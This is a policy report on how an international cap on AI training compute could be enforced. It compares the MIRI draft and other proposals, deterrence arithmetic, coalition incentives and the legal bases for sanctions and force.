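# Enforcing international limits on AI computing power against those who ignore them

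## What the limits would be and who might break them

An international limit on AI computing power would be an agreement among states to cap the computation that anyone may use to train an AI system. No such agreement is in force. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several, mostly because they fear that developers will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. The drafts share a basic design, the compute-restriction regime, in which member states license or forbid the largest training runs and monitor the chips that could carry them out. Members would also need a way to deal with a government or company that ignored the cap.

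### Why the proposals target computing power

Compute means the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Training creates a model. Computers process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a company with millions of users may use a great deal in total to run its models.

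The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a regime could use either measure to set its threshold, the level above which it monitors or forbids training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 (a quadrillion) operations a second at a precision common in training. A warehouse of mixed chips with the combined computing power of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents, however many chips it holds.

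Developers need algorithms, data, skilled staff and chips. A large stock of chips is harder to move across a border than an algorithm, which can be emailed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argue that states could verify limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. Since only a few companies make the most advanced chips, states could count new ones as they leave the factory, search for those already installed and refuse to supply a violator. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 10 megawatts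 of power, which would make it hard to disguise as an ordinary office.

Compute is still imperfect as a target for regulation. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, so a large data centre doesn't prove a breach, and inspectors have to find out what its chips are doing. Algorithms and data also improve, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP next year will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. A fixed threshold therefore permits stronger systems over time.

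### How high the thresholds would be

Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no permission. Their draft would also require monitoring of any cluster, or linked group of chips, larger than 16 H100-equivalents. People could keep using existing models.

Three other proposals from 2025 set higher limits. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed 10^25 FLOP, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues and the physicist Anthony Aguirre both proposed 10^27. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the Scher, Miotti and Aguirre proposals would all have an authority approve training before it begins, and the latter two would also license developers or users. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead include licences enforced by software built into the chip.

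The gaps between the thresholds are easier to grasp when expressed as time on chips. The figures below assume that each H100 sustains half its peak speed, or 5 × 10^14 operations a second. The figures would roughly halve if training used less precise arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast.

| Proposal | Threshold (total FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
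| Scher and colleagues, monitored above | 10^22 | about 2 weeks | about 33 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues, forbidden above | 10^24 | about 4 years | about 2.3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | about 40 years | about 23 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | about 4,000 years | about 6 years |

The 16-chip rule fits the 10^24 FLOP limit fairly well, since the owner of an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about four years to reach it. It fits the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP less well, because the same owner could pass it in two weeks without any inspector knowing. Near that lower limit, the MIRI draft therefore depends on unmonitored owners to ask for approval.

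Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an American one. Both models appeared in 2025, and both exceed the limit in the MIRI draft, so the draft would prohibit training runs of a size developers have already completed. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow both, and a limit of 10^27 would allow a run 200 times the size of the larger one. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They would let the parties change it during negotiations or afterwards.

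But a low threshold makes enforcement harder. With 1,000 H100s, a developer could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks, and many companies can afford that many chips. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within eight months takes about 100,000 H100s, which only governments and very large companies are likely to assemble. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the number of actors able to break an agreement grows as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Improving algorithms also increase this number, because a regime meant to hold capabilities steady has to keep lowering its threshold.

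Whether such limits are warranted is disputed. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. The figure reflects opinion, since nobody can measure the risk. They concede that a halt would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. The US government gives more weight to such drawbacks. President Donald Trump said in November 2026 that he was open to reasonable rules, but not to any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026) in the Epoch Times article *Bessent*. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits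 Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, and whether developers will learn to control advanced systems before they build them.

### Five kinds of violator

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. A regime therefore has to deal with non-members as well as members. A non-compliant actor here means any state, company or group that exceeds the limits, whether or not it ever accepted them. Five situations call for different responses.

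A party to the agreement may cheat in secret. It could train a model on hidden capacity, meaning chips that the monitors do not know about, or pass off forbidden training on declared chips as ordinary use. Iraq similarly ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and inspectors uncovered the extent of that programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. A secret cheat has already consented to inspections, which gives an advantage to the coalition, the group of states that acts together to enforce the limits. The coalition's difficulty is discovering the breach and then proving it to other governments.

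When a party breaks the limits openly, proof matters much less. In 2019, a year after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Iran announced that it was exceeding the deal's limits, and international inspectors confirmed it. The remaining parties had to decide how much pressure to apply and how long to wait for results. Parties to an AI agreement might have little time to wait. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to finish a forbidden run after starting it. On the assumptions above, an owner of 10,000 H100s could pass the 10^25 threshold in 23 days, and sanctions rarely change a government's policy that fast.

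Allowing members to withdraw from the treaty also creates a legal problem, because a state that gives proper notice may have broken no promise by the time it begins training. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A member of a compute agreement could build large data centres for permitted uses, under full monitoring, and then leave with the chips in place. The coalition would at least know where those chips were when inspections ended.

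A state that never joined has not declared its chips or admitted inspectors, so the coalition knows less about it and has a weaker legal claim against it. India, Pakistan and Israel all developed nuclear weapons outside the NPT. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions where those fail. They believe it could suppress dangerous development in the rest. No such coalition exists, and the forecast depends heavily on both leading powers staying committed.

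The last case is a private actor, such as a company or criminal group, whose host state cannot or will not stop it. A government that lacks the means might welcome foreign technical help or a joint police operation. A government that protects the company is much closer to a violator itself, so it makes more sense to press the government than the company alone. The risk from private actors depends a good deal on where the threshold is set, because few of them could hide a run of 10^27 FLOP, but a modest data centre could carry out one just above 10^24.

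A government can also move between these positions. After inspectors catch it cheating, it might defy the coalition openly for some months and then announce that it is leaving. Each step would change what evidence the coalition has and what measures it could lawfully take.

### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition. The two governments held their first formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. After Trump received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue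 amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

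Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

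Bessent announced the most specific result a day later, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no particular limits on military systems. The report also said that Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

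On the same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. In the remarks Frudd reported, he also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations". That is a softer position than the one he took at the summit, but it commits him to very little. UDN reported that the two governments had meanwhile confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. The outcome of that session is unclear.

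Neither government has accepted a limit on training compute. The agenda that Bessent described covers testing, human control and incident reports, and a state could cooperate fully on all three while training models of any size. Xi has called for international cooperation, open-source AI and support for developing countries, none of which implies a limit. The United States does restrict compute, but its restrictions target China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips. A halt has some support in the US Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

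## Who would enforce the limits and what would hold them together

Published coalition designs differ on which states should start. MIRI would have the United States and China lead from the beginning. Amadori and co-authors would begin with middle powers, states that have some influence but no frontier AI industry, and use economic pressure to bring the superpowers in later. Several other authors propose a club whose members get access to advanced chips or to each other's markets. All of these coalitions would depend on their members to punish violators, and punishment also hurts the states that carry it out.

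### MIRI's council of two

Article III of the MIRI draft would give the coalition two organs. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and proposing changes to the technical rules. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the Director-General before the term ended.

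The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the training thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve in writing any training run large enough to need permission. Only Council members would pay into the regular budget.

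The MIRI draft doesn't require a superpower to put an international body above itself, which sceptics doubt one would ever do. Scher and colleagues centralise only a few functions and expect the United States and China to check on each other with their own intelligence services. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, likewise thinks states are too protective of their AI industries to let an international agency regulate them directly, at least for now.

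But the vetoes that make the arrangement acceptable also weaken it. As worded, Article III would let either government veto a challenge inspection on its own soil. The main restraint on each superpower would be the prospect of the other resuming training. That threat is believable, but carrying it out would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

Taiwan is a further complication, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for chips similar to Taiwan's existing one for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

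MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to a wartime alliance between enemies. The more usual comparison is with the NPT, which left five states with nuclear weapons and tried to stop others from getting them, whereas a halt on superintelligence would also bind the leading powers. As evidence that rivals can accept such sacrifices, the essay cites Britain and the Soviet Union fighting Nazi Germany together, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspending their civil war to fight Japan.

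These cases show that hostile governments can cooperate against a common danger, but the list includes only alliances that formed. In the summer of 1939 Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a pact against Germany, and in August the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead. In the Chinese partnership, Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, while the two sides were still allied. The longest alliance on MIRI's list lasted about ten years, while a halt might have to last for decades. MIRI concedes that critics could call the threat from superintelligence unclear, but expects it to become clearer.

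Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a superpower a more self-interested reason to stop. A government might race because it expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that if it would, racing is extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of damage to liberal democracy. This argument should persuade leaders who expect such an advantage more than those who see AI as an ordinary economic contest, since the latter have less reason to fear the race.

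### Starting with the middle powers

The agreement proposed by Amadori and co-authors could begin without the consent of either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, which the European Union and India together would roughly meet. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence.

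All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so that the target could not concentrate its retaliation on one of them. As more states joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow. The authors hope that both superpowers would eventually join, because each would see that joining could isolate its rival.

Middle powers have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are among the three main suppliers of the fast memory those chips need. But ASML builds its machines' light source in San Diego, so the US government has leverage over the company too. Many middle powers also rely on the United States for defence.

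Washington could therefore approach them one at a time, offering one government a security guarantee and threatening another with tariffs. One of the proposal's authors has conceded that the first version did not address this. He suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect, but he expects the coalition to hold only if its leaders are convinced that their countries would lose their independence even in the best outcome of the race.

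Another objection is that a superpower that expects to reach superintelligence within two to five years might accept enormous economic losses for the chance to win. The reply is that sanctions would at least slow its programme while the middle powers prepared stronger measures. Even so, the coalition would have the least leverage in its first years, when it would be easiest to break up.

### Chips and markets as the price of compliance

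*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. A certified state would have to license the development of large models, the companies that train them and the bigger data centres. The paper's example of a threshold for models is 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as MIRI's limit. Above it, a developer would need a licence, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid the training run. Member states would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips.

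Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards but cannot enforce them itself. The US aviation regulator assesses whether other governments meet the standards and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its government does not. Trager and colleagues also cite Steven Hoffman and others, who found in 2022 that treaties linked to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims. Governments may attach trade measures to the treaties they already care about, which could explain some of the difference.

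Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He argues that suppliers would have more leverage than they have in the nuclear trade, because many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, while the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting states control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

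Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal, members would also help poorer members profit from AI, perhaps through cash, cheap access to models or computing capacity for running them. They would regulate their own developers and keep dangerous capabilities from outsiders. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe warns that a state might join, collect chips or model weights, and then leave with them. Remote access to a data centre reduces this risk, since the supplier can end it overnight but can't easily recover chips it has shipped.

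The United States has already used chips as a diplomatic tool. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers with different access to American AI chips, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that any replacement should keep some form of tiers and use chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states". Such deals serve American interests rather than a common limit. They may also make other governments doubt that complying with an agreement would be enough to secure their supply.

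These bargains would restrict the leading powers less than MIRI's proposal would, which makes them easier to accept. Belfield would even let the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint project. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, because they expect agreement there to take longer. A government could therefore run a very large military project without losing its certificate. Access to foreign chips also matters less to a state that can make its own, which O'Keefe notes China is trying to do.

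### When breaking the limit pays

Scholars have long argued about how far treaties need penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or the time it takes to change an economy, and thought governments could manage these problems through reporting, negotiation and practical help. One such case arose under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline for ending production of the main group of chemicals. The parties agreed on a later schedule and foreign funding, and Russia stopped production in 2000.

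George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance looks high because most treaties require little of their members. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger punishment to hold.

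Some governments would breach limits on compute because they lacked the capacity to comply, and others would do so deliberately. The MIRI draft would give members 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared facility. Many governments would probably miss that deadline for lack of staff or records, and helping them would do more good than sanctioning them. The case for sanctions would be stronger against a government that deliberately trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. The draft is a very deep agreement by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's definition, because it would forbid training runs of a size that developers have already completed.

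A simple calculation shows what it takes to deter a deliberate violator. Let G be what the state gains from the violation and L what it loses if the coalition imposes its penalty. Let p be the chance that the coalition detects the violation, and q the chance that it then carries out the penalty. If the violator keeps its gain even after the penalty, violation pays when

G > p × q × L

The numbers below are invented, and the units could stand for tens of billions of dollars.

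| Situation | G | p | q | L | Expected loss (p × q × L) | Does violation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable coalition | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 16 | No |
| Divided coalition | 10 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Poor detection | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Prize that seems decisive | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | 40 | 32 | Yes |

Halving the coalition's resolve (q) weakens deterrence as much as halving its chance of detecting the breach. Better monitoring can't fully make up for a divided coalition. With q at 0.25, even perfect detection would raise the violator's expected loss only to 10, which equals its gain.

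When the prize looks decisive, a penalty of 40 fails even if it is certain to follow detection. The coalition then has to stop the training run, so that the violator loses the gain as well. In that case violation pays only when

p × q < G / (G + L)

For a gain of 10, the coalition can deter the violator if it has at least a 20% chance of both detecting and stopping the run. For a gain of 100, it needs a chance of about 71%, so if p is 0.8, it would have to act successfully about nine times in ten. This supports MIRI's view that a coalition can't rely on threats alone and must be able to defeat an attempt. The draft's last resorts, which it calls Protective Actions, include sabotage and seizure.

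The formula assumes that a government knows its own gain, but much of that gain may come from fear. A state that suspects its rival of secret training has more reason to start its own. Monitoring that shows the rival is complying would therefore lower G as well as raise p. This effect fits Chayes and Chayes's approach better than their critics' approach.

### Who would carry out the penalty

The value of q depends on whether the members are willing to act, and each has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose each of ten states would lose 3 units by joining a sanction, and each state that joins weakens the violator enough to give all ten 1 unit of extra security. If everyone joins, each state gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. A state that stays out while the other nine join gains 9 and loses nothing. A state that joins loses 3 and adds only 1 to its own security, so it does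 better by staying out whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody imposes the sanction.

Trager and colleagues would change these incentives by making enforcement a condition of certification. Each member would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law, and a member that dropped them could lose access to the other members' markets. If that access were worth 5 units, a member would lose 5 by staying out of the restrictions and a net 2 by joining them. Trager and colleagues observe that states would then have to act together to avoid enforcement, whereas normally they have to act together to enforce anything. The middle-power proposal might adopt heavy penalties for defectors, which would work the same way.

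The arrangement depends on the largest markets staying in. If one of them left and the value of access to the rest fell from 5 units to 1, the remaining members would save money by dropping their restrictions too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others could follow one after another.

Large states can also make enforcement easier. If the United States gained 4 units of security from its own sanctions and lost 3 by imposing them, it would impose them whether or not anyone else helped. This is a good reason to put the two largest powers at the centre, as MIRI does, provided the violator is another state. Sanctions against one of those two would harm the other members far more, because they trade with it heavily and may depend on it for protection. If nine states would each lose 10 units by sanctioning it and gain only 9 even with full participation, refusing would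 be in their common interest, and a rule against free-riding would not change that.

### What states outside the coalition could do

Critics of a halt argue that it would slow only the cautious countries while reckless ones carried on. MIRI accepts that non-members could do a good deal of harm even without building superintelligence. They could hire researchers away from member states or host secret projects for a member. Their companies, free of compliance costs, could undercut firms inside the coalition and would then lobby their own governments to stay out. Non-members would also have to be monitored, and this would be hardest at the beginning, when there were many states to watch and few members to share the work.

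MIRI proposes making membership attractive and denying outsiders the means to compete. Members would have access to computing for permitted uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Members would ban imports of AI services from outsiders, who could not buy advanced chips or the equipment to make them. Members' citizens and companies would be banned from assisting forbidden research, even abroad, and the coalition would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. A withdrawing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

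MIRI also expects the outsiders' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete, but better algorithms would let them do more with the chips they had left. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. Over three years it would fall by a factor of 27, so a state that had lost half its chips could still do work that would once have taken about 13 times its original stock. The estimate describes a period of open worldwide research, and progress would probably be slower for an isolated state whose best potential collaborators could not legally help it. MIRI thinks such a state would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage in compute. The length of that delay is a guess, because nobody has observed how fast algorithms improve under a research ban.

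Which states join therefore matters more than how many. A coalition of the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would control nearly all production of advanced chips and most of the existing stock, and the remaining states would find it very hard to catch up. If 150 states formed a coalition without the United States or China, the largest AI developers would be free to continue, and the members would have to persuade or coerce a power much stronger than any of them.

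## What legal authority a coalition would have

A coalition would have no general authority to order states to stop training AI models, so to act lawfully it would need a legal basis for each measure. International law offers five, in rising order of force: consent by treaty, the freedom not to trade, countermeasures, orders from the UN Security Council, and self-defence. Countermeasures are allowed only against a state that has broken an obligation, the Security Council can act only if none of its permanent members objects, and self-defence requires an armed attack. These conditions might all be absent when a state that never joined the agreement trains a large model on its own soil.

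### Consent and the states that withhold it

A government that joined the MIRI draft would accept the training limits, continuous monitoring of its large data centres and up to 20 challenge inspections a year. It could not later object that these measures violated its sovereignty. It would also have to enforce the limits on companies in its own territory.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, limits this method. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any such obligation expressly in writing. Without the rule in Article 34, any two governments could sign away the rights of a third. The United States never ratified the Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that develops when states follow a practice because they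 believe the law requires it.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied the same principle to weapons in 1986, when it ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. It held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. The reasoning applies at least as well to data centres. A government outside a compute agreement would not breach it by training a model above the threshold, just as India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, did not breach that treaty by building nuclear weapons.

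According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article I of the MIRI draft would not oblige members to enforce the ban on outsiders, only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Members are free to make that promise to one another. A parallel draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, goes further and would let only parties own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Outsiders would have no legal duty to obey this rule, although members could achieve much the same result by refusing to sell them chips. The drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to revise the text.

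A treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law. This usually takes years of widespread practice, and a state that objects from the start can generally stay exempt. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a quicker route by arguing that states already have a duty to regulate AI. It bases this duty partly on human rights law and partly on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse ignoring a serious danger. Human rights law has the practical advantage that its courts already exist and can hear complaints.

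Climate law gives the argument some support. In July 2025 the ICJ advised that customary law obliges every state, including those that have joined no climate treaty, to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A similar duty for AI would bind states outside an AI treaty, but it would not cap computing power. A government could license its developers, test their models and still allow a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and no court has held that this would be unlawful.

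### Refusing to trade

Coalition members could stop selling chips to an outsider without accusing it of anything, unless they had promised to trade with it. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that the American trade embargo did not breach the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs, but did breach a 1956 treaty in which the United States had promised Nicaragua freedom of commerce. Most states have since made many such promises.

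The most important rules are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI forbids most bans and quotas on exports and imports. Article XXI makes an exception for any action a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include trade that supplies armed forces and an "emergency in international relations".

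The United States maintains that each government decides for itself when the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over the transit of goods. It held that a government may largely define its own security interests, but that a panel can check whether the emergency exists. In December 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, because the tensions behind them were not grave enough. The United States appealed, and because the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019, the ruling never became binding.

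A ban on chip sales to a state that was openly racing towards superintelligence might pass the 2019 test, especially if its military was involved. A peaceful country merely refusing to join would be harder to describe as an emergency. WTO members could settle the matter with a waiver, as they did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another to keep out stones that finance rebel armies. Even without a waiver, the legal risk would be modest, because a state that wins a WTO case can at most get permission to retaliate with trade restrictions. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has tightened the controls since.

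### Countermeasures against a breach

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking its obligations. Coalition members might freeze a violator's central bank reserves or suspend an aviation agreement with it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in 2001. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily.

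Before taking countermeasures, a state must ask the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Countermeasures can't involve force and must be proportionate. They must end when the violator complies and should be reversible as far as possible.

Normally only an injured state may take countermeasures. If one country trains a forbidden model in secret, it may be hard to say which other country it has injured. The Commission dealt with this problem by recognising a class of treaties in which one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Its commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example, because each party's restraint depends on everyone else's. A compute agreement fits this description well, so every party could claim to be injured by another's violation without proving separate damage.

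Lawyers disagree about whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures, for instance when a government breaks a duty owed to the whole world. The Commission could not settle the point, and in Article 54 it preserved uninjured states' right to take "lawful measures" without specifying whether these include countermeasures. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ denied the United States a right to take countermeasures on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbours.

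State practice has since become more permissive. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, although Russia had attacked none of them. Estonia declared in 2019 that uninjured states may help a victim of cyber operations with countermeasures, but France took the opposite view the same year.

Even if Estonia's view prevailed, a coalition could not lawfully take countermeasures against a non-party that had broken no obligation. It would first have to establish a duty like the one *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* proposes, then show that the training run violated it.

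### The Security Council and the veto

Chapter VII of the UN Charter offers the best legal basis for enforcing the limits against states outside the coalition. When the Security Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order economic measures under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. Nearly every state belongs to the UN and has therefore agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, that obligation overrides any conflicting obligations under other treaties.

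The UN Security Council has made general rules that bind all states. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups, regardless of which treaties it has signed. A similar resolution could impose a compute threshold on all states. The Council has wide discretion over what counts as a threat to international peace and security, and in 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as one.

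A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Even if the United States and China led the coalition, Britain, France or Russia could still use its veto to protect itself or a partner. Chapter VII would therefore work best against a state with no powerful ally, and it would not work against a permanent member. To avoid the veto, the parallel draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* site gives the five powers seats on a separate 15-member council that decides by majority. That council could rule against a permanent member that had joined the treaty, but it would have no authority over states outside it.

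In 2004 a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan considered what a government should do about a danger that was serious but not yet imminent. The panel recommended putting the evidence to the Security Council, and argued that if the Council declined to act, there would still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. This argument is less convincing for AI training, because a large data centre could pass MIRI's limit within days. But the buildings, power supply and chips take much longer to assemble, and a coalition that noticed them early could go to the Council before training began.

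### What Articles XII and XV could do

Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come before force, but their draft doesn't require the Council's approval. Under Article XII, any single party could take Protective Actions if it had "credible evidence" that a state or other actor was working towards superintelligence in breach of the draft's rules, or imminently intended to. The permitted actions range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state would publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards but would not have to approve it beforehand.

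Violating the rules on undeclared chips or chip production could trigger an action, as could exceeding the limits on training. The parallel draft also has parties assume that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Members would then not have to argue about motives, but they would be treating a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1 as an attempt to build superintelligence. Non-parties have not agreed to that assumption, so the coalition would have to prove its case against them.

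| Clause in the MIRI draft | Effect between parties | Effect on a state outside |
|---|---|---|
| Articles I and IV: no superintelligence, limits on training | Binding, and a breach allows countermeasures | None |
| Article XII: force on credible evidence | Possibly valid as consent given in advance | None, so the coalition needs Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence |
| Article XII: parties do not treat Protective Actions as aggression | Parties give up reprisals and sanctions | None, so the target and its allies keep their right of self-defence |
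| Article XV: 12 months' notice, chips removed or disabled | Binding, and unmet duties survive withdrawal | None for a state that never joined |
| Article XV: Protective Actions can continue after withdrawal | Gives parties warning | Creates no authority for force against a state that has left |

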